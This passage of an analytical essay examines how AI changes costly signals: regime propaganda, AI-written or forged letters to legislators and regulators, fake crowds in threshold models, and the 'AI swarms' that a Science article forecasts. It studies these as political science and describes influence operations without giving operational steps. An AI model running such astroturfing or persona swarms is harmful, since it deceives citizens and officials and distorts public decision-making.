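If the punishment for protesting is heavy, the message takes away more hope than it adds outrage and the person stays at home, but if there is no punishment, the same message makes the person slightly more willing to protest. Lutscher and Donnay explain the American result in a similar way, arguing that citizens of a democracy have a right to protest and mostly need not fear severe consequences. The police response in 2020 was often forceful, so American protesters still risked some punishment, but they had less to lose than Venezuelans did.

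Punishment cannot explain why the effect vanished in Türkiye, since the country had the same government a few months later. The researchers suspect that opponents who can see a large campaign on their own side learn less from a government video. A packed rally gives them direct evidence of how many others would turn out. Viewers may also have seen so much similar material during the campaign that one more video made no difference. The Chinese reversal suggests a further limit, because propaganda about a specific policy can signal which protests the state might tolerate. Together, these findings suggest that a show of strength deters best when punishment is credible, the opposition is not visibly mobilizing, and the message does not suggest that protest will be tolerated, but a government facing a crisis may have none of these advantages.

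All of these results measure what people said they would do or support shortly after seeing one or two messages. The researchers had good reason not to test real protest, since encouraging or discouraging it in an authoritarian country could put participants in danger. Lutscher and Donnay cite earlier research in which stated willingness was often associated with actual dissent, but they treat their own figures only as a proxy. The results could understate or overstate the effect on real protest. Years of daily broadcasts may discourage people far more than one three-minute video, but someone who tells a survey during a quiet period that protest is pointless might decide differently on seeing a crowd in the street.

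## What happens to signals when AI makes them cheap

According to the signalling theory, hard propaganda deters protest because a weak regime could not afford as much of it as a strong one. The model in the previous section suggests that AI could make it harder for rulers to look powerful, because it makes text, images and video cheaper for everyone.

### Ten times the propaganda for the same money

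In that model, a volume of propaganda m shows strength if it lies between D/b and D/a, where D is the value of looking strong and a and b are the unit costs for a strong and a weak regime. Suppose that AI multiplies both costs by the same factor f, which is less than 1. The range becomes

D/(f·b) ≤ m ≤ D/(f·a)

In the earlier example, D = 12, a = 1 and b = 3, so the range was 4 to 12. If AI cuts costs to a tenth (f = 0.1), the range becomes 40 to 120.

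The strong regime still has to spend at least 4, which used to buy 4 units of propaganda at 1 each and now buys 40 at 0.1 each. Citizens see ten times as much propaganda but learn the same thing from it. The factor f cancels out because total spending is what keeps the weak regime from copying.

People can take in only so much, however. Suppose nobody notices any difference beyond 30 units. At the new prices, a weak regime can produce 30 units for 9, which is less than the 12 it gains by looking strong, so it will match any volume citizens can notice. With these numbers, volume stops working as a signal once costs fall by more than about 87 per cent. If costs fell only to a fifth of their original level, volumes between 20 and 30 would still work.

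AI may also save a weak regime more than a strong one. In the original example, the weak regime's costs were higher because it had to bribe or threaten people to do the work, and a language model can do that work without bribes or threats. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small models on ordinary hardware write political messages in the voices of invented characters, and concluded that both small and large groups could now automate the whole process. The table shows what happens as the two regimes' costs converge.

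| | Strong regime's unit cost (a) | Weak regime's unit cost (b) | Volumes that show strength | Least the strong regime must spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 3 | 4 to 12 | 4 |
| Both costs fall to a tenth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 40 to 120 | 4 |
| The weak regime's cost falls further | 0.1 | 0.12 | 100 to 120 | 10 |
| Costs become equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | Only 120 | 12 |

As the gap in costs narrows, the strong regime has to spend more to stand out. When the costs are equal, the range shrinks to a single point where both regimes would break even, so there is no reason for one to broadcast and the other to hold back.

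Which ruler suffers from this depends on what citizens assume when they can't tell a strong regime from a weak one. In the earlier example, a citizen who thought the two equally likely joined the protest, so a strong regime loses the protection its propaganda used to give it. But a citizen who is three-quarters sure that the regime is strong puts the protest's chance of success at 50 per cent, below the 55 per cent needed to join, and stays at home. In that case a weak regime benefits, because its thin propaganda would once have shown citizens that it was weak.

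All this assumes that people notice how cheap propaganda has become. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change Games*, built a model in which they don't. Citizens take every message at face value, so the government looks stronger when it sends messages and weaker when the opposition does. In the model, a government close to collapse stops spending on propaganda because it has almost nothing left to gain, while the opposition communicates more. The opposition also communicates more when its messages cost less relative to what it would win. Under these assumptions, cheap AI would help topple governments that were already close to falling.

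People may be slow to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that readers still form overly positive impressions of people from their written messages, even though AI writing tools are now common. Those messages were personal, and the effect may be weaker for political ones, since people are more suspicious of state television than of a letter from an acquaintance. Still, for some years people could keep giving messages credit for effort that is no longer needed to produce them.

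### What stays expensive

Writing is only part of the cost of propaganda. A government that wants the same bulletin on every channel each evening also has to control the channels, and AI does little to reduce that cost. Suppose each unit of propaganda costs either regime 0.5 for writing, while airtime costs the strong regime 0.5 and the weak regime 2.5, which gives the original totals of 1 and 3. If AI cuts the cost of writing to 0.05, the totals fall to 0.55 and 2.55, and the amount of propaganda that shows strength now ranges from about 4.7 to 21.8 units. The top of the range is 4.6 times the bottom, up from three times, and the strong regime can set itself apart for about 2.6 instead of 4. So AI may make propaganda that only a government could impose more informative, even as it weakens messages that anyone could post.

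A ruler who understood this would put less effort into producing large amounts of online content and more into things that rivals can't copy, such as compulsory broadcasts, parades and rallies that people have to attend. Compelled speech also keeps its value, because a chatbot could easily have written the dreams that the Syrian soldiers recited but could not have made the soldiers recite them.

Photographs may lose their value as signals. A president whose generals had deserted him could use an image generator to fake the kind of picture that deterred Venezuelans, and the fake could work at least until a general denied it. A live appearance before a crowd would then be more convincing than a picture of one.

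Arguably, AI itself could instead become the expensive thing that shows strength. If one government has computing power, data and models that others can't obtain, its costs fall while a weaker government's stay the same, and the gap between them widens. For example, the morning after a banned rally, a government could text everyone who attended, naming the street where they stood and the friends they came with. Each message costs almost nothing to write, but only a government with phone records, cameras and the means to combine them could send thousands of accurate ones. The recipients can check the details themselves, and will probably conclude that the next rally is riskier than they had thought.

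This works only if ordinary people can see the advantage. Few viewers would notice that a better model had written the evening news. An advantage in writing also may not last, since researchers have already made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A government's records on its citizens are harder for others to copy. The government might also bluff by sending a vague warning to every phone in the district, so the messages' accuracy is a much better signal than their number. The idea is still a conjecture, since the experiments in the previous section tested older kinds of propaganda.

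### Letters from people who may not exist

Citizens send signals to governments too. A letter to a legislator shows that somebody cared enough to write it, which a tick on a survey does not. Suppose 100 people in a district care intensely about a bill and would put in 10 units of effort to be heard, while 900 care slightly and would put in 1. If writing a letter takes 3 units, only the 100 who care intensely write. If AI cuts the effort to 0.5, all 1,000 write, and only one letter in ten comes from somebody who cares intensely. The legislator then learns more about how many people have a view but much less about how strongly they hold it.

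Nobody in this example has lied. Forgery, in which a campaign sends letters in the names of people who never agreed to them or don't exist, is a separate problem and older than chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked for comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which limit how internet providers treat different kinds of traffic. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University describe the result in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. A campaign against the rules generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported them generated 7 million with a script. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent of them.

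In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether a language model could remove that giveaway. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between human and AI letters. The reply rate for AI letters was only about two percentage points lower than for the students' letters. There was almost no difference on gun control and health policy, and a gap of about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some AI letters contained mistakes that gave away their origin, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

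A current model would make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3 did. In the experiment, legislators' offices treated AI letters almost like real ones when they had no particular reason to be suspicious. But a reply takes an office very little effort, so we can't tell from this result whether a large number of AI letters would change how a legislator votes.

### Public comments in California

A dispute over gas heaters in southern California looked like the first clear case of AI-generated comments swaying a regulator. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract a handful. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which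 also ran as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. A public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick, and his lobbying firm's clients included the parent company of the local gas utility.

The evidence does not fully support the headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, although he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region, so 20,000 genuine emails would mean a response rate of about 4 per cent, which is not absurd. But one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written,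 and several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. When staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, only five replied, of whom two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them.

Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but it is not certain that they decided it. The consultant also pointed to opposition from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about costs.

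*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for the campaign, and staff at the air regulator later recommended a one-year delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the council would not explain what the money was for. Takemura adds that ten people whose names were on comments denied sending them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named had not written them.

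Twenty-two Californian officials have asked prosecutors to investigate the two air-quality campaigns, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which supported the southern California rules. Until an investigation establishes how the campaigns produced their letters, these cases are better evidence about impersonation than about AI. They also show that extra letters matter most where few people usually comment. Eighty-five emails can look like a public outcry to a local board that usually hears from five people, but would go unnoticed among the comments on a famous federal rule.

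### Volume and substance in Washington

Federal agencies receive far more comments than they used to and have less reason to count them. Marcum and Paine (2026) calculated in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the main federal website published about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. Most of the growth came from a few proposals that attracted organised campaigns. The law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and the arguments in the comments matter more under it.

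Journalists count public comments on proposed rules, and until recently anyone could inflate the count on Regulations.gov. The site's form asked how many people a comment represented and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change the rules for federal grants, when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

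The substance of a comment is harder to fake. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match 42.3 million comments, sent to 44 agencies over ten years, with the final rules. About 30 per cent of commenters brought specialised knowledge. Agencies directly adopted a comment's wording 11 per cent of the time when it concerned a provision they later changed, and 26 per cent of the time when it concerned a new provision. An agency that uses comments as a source of information rather than a measure of feeling has less to fear from a flood of fluent letters.

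AI could still make the information in public comments worse. Spangher and colleagues asked several models how proposed rules should change, and only 18 to 30 per cent of the feedback matched points that real people had made. The models tended to leave out the citations and personal experience that make a comment useful. Most also agreed with the government's claims far more often than with labour unions' claims, in the extreme cases 68 per cent of the time compared with 26 per cent. A union member who asked a chatbot for a comment without telling it what to argue might submit something closer to the agency's view.

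### What happened to job applications

The best measurements of how readers react when writing takes little effort come from a labour market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short contracts by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

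Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more closely to the job, and were more likely to do the job well if hired. Employers seem to have known this. A proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250.

After language models spread, the average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, and the average proposal was better tailored. But the same improvement in tailoring was now worth only about $15 to a worker. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the job successfully.

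Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without written proposals as a signal. Employers hired workers from the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a way to show they were worth it, they lost work to cheaper rivals. The simulation removed the signal completely, so the actual effect on this website was probably smaller.

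*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform and also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. The two results are compatible because employers can fill just as many jobs at similar pay while giving more of them to weaker candidates. Cui and colleagues warn that the harm could be greater where readers have fewer other credible signals. A legislator reading a stranger's email is in that position, with no star rating or record of past work to consult.

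Online petitions provide a less direct test. In 2023 Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks earlier than in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this gap to compare the countries. The tool made the typical petition about 50% longer and made petitions more alike. Independent raters also found petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive and better written on average. Yet petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment. The new petitions resembled successful older ones in length and vocabulary, but those features may never have caused the success. Perhaps people who wrote long, careful petitions also pressed their friends harder to sign, and the tool made petitions longer without making their writers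 do more of this.

### Who loses when officials stop trusting letters

Officials who discount their mail still need to know what people want, so they will rely more on sources they can recognise. Trade associations, lobbyists, unions and donors can all make their views known without mass emails. The southern California campaign had the support of named businesses and local governments, which would have mattered even without the emails. The main losers are people who care intensely about something but have no organisation behind them and no other way to show it. They are in much the same position as the able freelancers, who lost their best way to show their ability.

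Sincere writers on an unpopular or well-funded side may lose as well. Once people learn that some of the emails against the heater rules were suspect, they can dismiss all the opposition as fake, including the residents who came to the meeting worried about their bills. For the same reason, even obviously forged letters would be enough for somebody who wanted officials to ignore the public.

Even before AI, letters to officials were not a fair measure of how much people cared. They also reflected the writer's time and education, because writing a letter takes less effort for a retired lawyer than for someone who works two jobs or writes English with difficulty. AI can help people with less time or education to be heard. Officials may then receive mail that represents the public better, even though they learn less from each letter.

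### Making it costly again

Agencies can guard against forgery by checking identities. The southern California agency has considered a secure portal for comments. Checks should come before submission, because only 3 per cent of the people the agency contacted after comments were submitted replied. But an identity check proves only that a person exists and agreed to send something. If a campaign persuades 20,000 real people to click a button, every comment will pass. The total is then about as useful as a petition count, and gives little evidence of how strongly anyone feels. Checks may also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting what a regulated company does.

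Software that detects AI text is less promising. Kreps and Kriner cited accuracy of close to 90 per cent. If an office receives 10,000 letters, 1,000 of them written by AI, and a detector classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly, it will flag 900 AI letters and 900 human ones, so half of the flagged letters will have been written by people. Even a perfect detector would flag letters from honest citizens who used AI to help with the wording.

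Kreps and Kriner also suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. A poll can reach people who would never write, but saying "very important" to a pollster takes no more effort than saying "not important", so polls are a weak guide to how strongly people feel. Attending a hearing still takes an evening, even with AI, so attendance is a better signal of how much people care. But it again favours those with free time, transport and childcare, and a wealthy campaign can pay for buses. Letting people speak by video would be fairer, but it would also take less effort and so weaken the signal.

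For detailed rules, agencies can ask commenters for evidence that fluent writing alone doesn't supply, such as a builder's figures on how many local homes would need rewiring. Commenters can invent figures, so officials would have to check the ones that mattered. Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven federal agencies already use AI to help analyse comments, which could make this sort of reading practical but could also give generic comments undeserved weight. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, is studying how agencies process comments and what part AI should play. The conference's members will consider the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

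## Changing what people expect others to do

Officials read letters to learn how many people care about an issue. Citizens also want to know this about each other, and when protest is dangerous, their safety may depend on it. In the decision rule from the first section, a person's estimate of the chance of success depends partly on how many others they expect to join, so anyone who can change that expectation can change what people do.

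### Knowing that others know

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) illustrates the problem with two colleagues, a man and a woman, on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does, and they are too far apart to talk. If the man can't tell whether the woman heard, he stays on the bus. Even if he sees her look up and knows that she heard, she may not know that he heard. In that case she will stay on, and since he can work this out, he stays on too. Neither goes for the drink, although both heard the invitation and wanted to accept it.

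People who share a belief can still lack common knowledge of it, which requires that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe argues that public ceremonies and rallies produce common knowledge because people in the audience can see one another paying attention. Popular television programmes have a similar effect, since viewers know that many others are watching. He found that advertising on these programmes could cost more per viewer, and that the companies willing to pay tended to sell things people want more when others have them too. He also notes that censors are usually hardest on public communication.

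By this reasoning, a chatbot that talks to a million people in private is badly suited to starting a protest. It may convince all of them that the government should go, but none of them learns that the others agree. An operator who wants them to act together needs something they can all see, such as a trending topic, a list of signatures or a crowd of accounts.

### Opposition that nobody can see

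In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The following spring, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions surprise almost everyone yet look inevitable afterwards. He attributed this to preference falsification, in which social or political pressure leads people to publicly state views they do not hold.

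People in Kuran's model choose a side in public by weighing the reward for belonging to it, which grows with the number of people on it, against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore the political outcome because one person's support hardly affects it.

A stripped-down version shows how this works. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people the person expects to back the opposition openly. Suppose the reward for joining a side equals its expected share, and the comfort of being honest equals the closeness of that side to the person's private view. Backing the opposition is then worth S + x, and backing the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person backs the opposition if

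x > 1 − S

Suppose that everyone has a private preference of 0.7 and expects 20 per cent of people to back the opposition. Since 0.7 is less than 0.8, everyone publicly supports a government that nobody prefers. If they come to expect more than 30 per cent to back the opposition, they all switch sides, although nobody's private view has changed.

Kuran's paper appeared in 1989, the year the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, to the surprise of many people who helped bring them down. The theory fits those events well, but it is hard to test because researchers can't easily measure preferences that people are hiding, and almost any sudden revolution looks like confirmation afterwards.

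### How one person can stop a crowd

Everyone in that example was alike, so they all switched at once. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models what happens when people differ. A person's participation threshold is the number of others they must see taking part before they join in. Someone with little to lose may have a threshold of zero. Someone with a family and a good job may wait for thousands, because the police are less likely to catch any one person in a large crowd.

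Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker.

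In general, if r people have joined so far, the next count will be the number of people whose thresholds are r or lower, and the crowd stops growing when the two numbers are equal. Small differences can matter even when the thresholds are not so neatly spaced. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12.2, the crowd stops at five or six people, but if it is 12.3, a difference too small for any pollster to measure, nearly all of them join.

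Real people are less exact than this. Someone who usually waits for two others to join will sometimes follow one. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) added a little of this randomness to simulated crowds. At one setting, a person who wants two companions and sees only one has a 45 per cent chance of joining at each step, so a single gap rarely stops the crowd for long. The randomness made outcomes more predictable and sometimes started crowds without an instigator, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. A large protest therefore probably does not depend on one person, though it may still depend on a fairly small number of early joiners.

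### Fake crowds and suspected ones

AI can supply convincing fake participants to join early, at least online. Suppose the 100 thresholds run from 10 to 109, so nobody will join until at least ten others appear to have joined. If ten fake participants appear and everyone takes them for real, the person with threshold 10 joins. That makes eleven, so the person with threshold 11 joins, and so on until all 100 real people have joined.

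This movement would collapse once the fakes were exposed. Only 100 people would remain, so those who wanted to see more than 100 would go home. The crowd would then be too small for some of the others, and it would keep shrinking until nobody was left. But in Granovetter's second crowd, which stalled because one threshold was 2 instead of 1, a single fake participant would be enough to get everyone to join. When the fake vanished, all 100 real people would still see enough others to stay. Synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement created by many AI-run accounts, can therefore prop up a movement that lacks the support to last, or start one that already had enough support. If Kuran is right, some dictatorships contain a great deal of opposition that only needs a trigger.

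Fake online supporters can't attend a protest, and the first real people to arrive would notice that they were alone. Synthetic consensus is therefore better suited to encouraging actions that people take online or decide on before they can see each other, such as signing a petition, withdrawing savings from a bank or staying away from work.

Suspicion of fakes can also stop a real movement. Suppose everyone in the original crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, assumes that half of any visible crowd is fake. The first person riots. The next needs one companion but counts the first rioter as half a person, so doesn't join. The riot ends with one participant, even though there were no fakes.

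That crowd is so finely balanced that any discount would stop it. A less fragile example is a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Share of the visible crowd that people assume is fake | Real people who join, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | Nearly all |
| 30 per cent | Nearly all |
| 40 per cent | About 11 |
| 50 per cent | About 8 |

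Moderate suspicion makes no difference here, but suspicion somewhere between 30 and 40 per cent stops the crowd while it is still tiny. The numbers are invented, and real people would trust friends more than strangers. Still, a government facing a protest might gain from bots that nobody believes, as with obviously forged letters to officials, or just from announcing that foreign bots wrote most of the protesters' posts.

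### Why propaganda can work on people who see through it

Economic theory suggests that false information can change what people expect others to do even when they are sceptical of it. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models a government that falls if enough citizens act against it, but only the government knows how many that would take. The government can spend resources to make itself look stronger in the media. Citizens know this and discount what they read, but they can't tell exactly by how much, because governments of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts. Nor can citizens pool everything they know. Some of the exaggeration therefore still affects them, and each citizen has reason to expect fewer others to act.

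Edmond distinguishes the quantity of information from its reliability, which is how far the media report the truth instead of what the government would like. When there are many outlets, citizens form nearly the same picture, so a small exaggeration can deter many of them from opposing the regime at once. In the model, greater quantity helps a regime exactly when greater reliability hurts it, and a given percentage rise in reliability has twice the effect of the same rise in quantity. A technology that raised both by the same percentage would therefore weaken the regime. Under the totalitarian governments of the early twentieth century, radio increased the quantity of information while its reliability fell, and both changes helped the rulers.

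AI could have the same effect as radio if it lets a government fill every outlet with its own message. But in Edmond's model, a greater quantity of information means that each citizen sees more clearly what the media as a whole report. A flood of contradictory AI posts might make that harder to see, and the government would lose some of its advantage.

Little (2017), in *Propaganda and credulity*, reaches a related result by assuming that some citizens are gullible. Citizens in this model want to support a government that performs well, but they also want to do what everyone else is doing. Let λ be the weight they put on matching others, from 0 to 1, and let ε be the share of people who believe propaganda completely. The people who know it is false still act as if they believed this fraction of the exaggeration:

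λε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))

| Weight on matching others (λ) | If 5 per cent believe the propaganda | If 25 per cent believe it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 0.75 | 13 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 0.95 | 49 per cent | 83 per cent |

When people care enough about fitting in, a lie that one person in twenty believes can make everyone else act as if about half of it were true. The sceptics adjust their behaviour towards that of the believers, then adjust it further to match one another. The believers don't adjust towards the sceptics, because they don't know there is a lie to correct for.

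Little assumes that the believers exist and that everyone knows how many there are. But sceptics respond to what they expect others to do, so they might behave in much the same way if they wrongly thought other people were gullible.

### Imagining gullible neighbours

A message can influence people through their guesses about how it affects others, an effect called presumed influence. Researchers tested for this in an online experiment with 895 Chinese internet users in July and August 2018. Some read or watched one of four real pieces of state propaganda: a short video about the country's progress, an article on its space programme, one calling China the world's largest democracy, or one about the worldwide popularity of a book by Xi Jinping. A control group saw none. Everyone answered questions about the government and their willingness to join a protest, then guessed how an average person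 would answer after seeing the same material.

| Question | Effect of propaganda on people's own answers | Effect on their guesses about an average person |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the government | Up 3.9 percentage points | Up 9.2 percentage points |
| Government's ability to keep society stable | No clear change | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Willingness to protest | No clear change | Down |

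People evidently thought that propaganda worked better on others than it had on them. Part of the gap may come from respondents exaggerating their own loyalty out of caution, which would leave their answers less room to rise. In the control group, respondents rated their own support for the government about 0.27 points higher than an average person's on a five-point scale.

Overall, the propaganda did not change people's own willingness to protest. The researchers argue that two effects cancelled out. Propaganda made people expect fewer others to join a protest, which made them less willing to go. But the articles about the space programme and Xi's book also made people more willing, perhaps because praise of the country's greatness made official misconduct harder to accept.

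To separate these effects, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case people's guesses about others. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both those guesses and people's own willingness to protest. Randomly assigning the propaganda did not guarantee this, because the researchers could not also assign the guesses. A timid person might stay home and also guess that everyone else would, and the analysis would then wrongly treat the guess as the cause. Respondents had also answered for themselves first, so some may have based their guesses about others on their own answers.

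The researchers calculated that a hidden factor would have to be fairly strong to erase the result. They also tested whether propaganda had changed people's own willingness to protest, which had then changed their guesses about others, and found no such effect. But the propaganda had not changed people's own willingness, so this test would probably have found nothing even if people had been guessing from their own feelings. The experiment is good evidence that people expect propaganda to influence others, but much weaker evidence that this expectation keeps them from protesting.

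### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

A better test would change people's expectations directly. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) did this with more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong before the annual 1 July march, a protest against Chinese Communist Party rule. A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of their classmates would, with a reward for accuracy. The day before, the researchers told a random group of the students how many had said they planned to go. After the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

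The threshold model predicts that people who learn of a larger crowd should be more likely to join it, but students in Hong Kong did the opposite. When those who had underestimated how many classmates planned to march learned the truth, they raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to march. Those who had overestimated lowered their estimates and became more likely to march. If the news also changed how well supported, and so how worthwhile, the cause seemed, that would have pushed the results the other way. Attendance was self-reported, though indirect questions suggested that the students were willing to be honest about sensitive political views.

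Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence for three explanations. If a march only needs a certain number of people, those who expect it to reach that number can stay home. The students also thought a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a crackdown. And marching in a small crowd shows friends more clearly how committed someone is.

These reasons may not apply to an uprising against a dictator. The march was a yearly event in a long campaign, and the Hong Kong government then still protected basic rights of assembly. A student who missed one march could go to the next, and one more marcher would make little difference to an already large crowd. The researchers expect people to follow each other more when a single protest will either bring down a ruler or end in the movement's defeat.

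Fake support could therefore backfire. If bots exaggerate the size of a peaceful, long-running campaign, its real supporters might conclude that it can manage without them. An opponent might even weaken the campaign more by faking support for it than by faking criticism.

### Beyond the reach of the broadcast

Where people do follow each other's lead, a message can change behaviour in places it never reaches. Evidence for this comes from Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide against the Tutsi minority in 1994 and killed at least half a million people. The radio station RTLM called for the killing and made it clear that the government would not punish those who took part.

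Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the station's effect by comparing villages with better and worse reception, which varied more or less at random because the country's hills blocked the signal. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the broadcasts, roughly a tenth of the total. Among militia members, he attributed about 6,000 to reception in their own villages and 16,000 to reception in neighbouring ones. Counting only people who could receive the signal would have missed most of the station's effect on the militias. He found no such spread among civilians outside the militias, and no effect from another station that did not call for genocide.

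The method measures where people could have heard the station, which is an imperfect guide to who listened. It also can't show that expectations were responsible for the effect. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the broadcasts won over a limited number of local leaders, who recruited people face to face in nearby villages. On this account, some people changed their minds, others learned that they would go unpunished, and others came under pressure from armed men they knew.

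### AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could soon manufacture this kind of social pressure. They describe swarms of AI agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision. One operator could run thousands of them, each with its own personality and memory. The agents would join online communities, talk like members, test which messages worked and stay for months. By repeating a message across many communities, they could make it seem within days that most people agreed with it.

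According to the article, suspicion could also do damage. Real users will sometimes look like bots, so people can discredit them by calling them bots. Some operators may be glad to get caught because exposure spreads distrust. In the threshold example, that distrust would lead people to assume that more of the crowd is fake.

Schroeder and colleagues present such swarms as imminent, so most of the harms they describe are forecasts. They write that past online manipulation has fuelled violence, including the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, but that field experiments have found modest changes in attitudes at most. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to reliance on human labour,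 blunt messages and slow adaptation, all of which AI can improve on. But if the same 1 per cent of users see most of a swarm's output, it will not look like a national majority, however well the posts are written.

Experiments have tested parts of the forecast. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people from Britain and the United States into group chats with three AI agents. In some chats all three agents disagreed with the person, and in others only one did. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three disagreed. On questions of value, such as which policy they preferred, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Some participants who thought the agents sounded scripted became more attached to their original opinions.

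This fits the idea that people treat agreement as evidence, but three opposing agents also supply more arguments than one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of hearing more reasons. Like the persuasion experiments, it measured only participants' own opinions, not their beliefs about other people's opinions.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to showing how AI could change a group's shared habits. The participants, some human and some AI, were paired at random over 40 rounds and described an ambiguous shape to each other. The researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions had become by the end.

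| Share of AI agents in the group | Agreement compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 8 per cent higher |
| 33.3 per cent | 23 per cent lower |
| 50 per cent | 15 per cent lower |
| 75 per cent | 4 per cent higher |

When a group included only a few AI agents, they helped the humans agree on human descriptions, which often compared the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit. When three-quarters of the participants were AI, the group instead agreed on the agents' descriptions, which mostly listed triangles and squares. People at first resisted wording that they thought came from an AI, but accepted it as it became more common.

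Nobody had told these agents to work together. They started from similar descriptions because they ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than the humans did. Many copies of a popular chatbot might therefore push a community in one direction without anyone planning it. But people have no stake in how they describe a shape, and may defend a political view much harder. In a large online community, an operator would also struggle to supply three-quarters of the participants that any one person hears from.

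### What recent campaigns achieved

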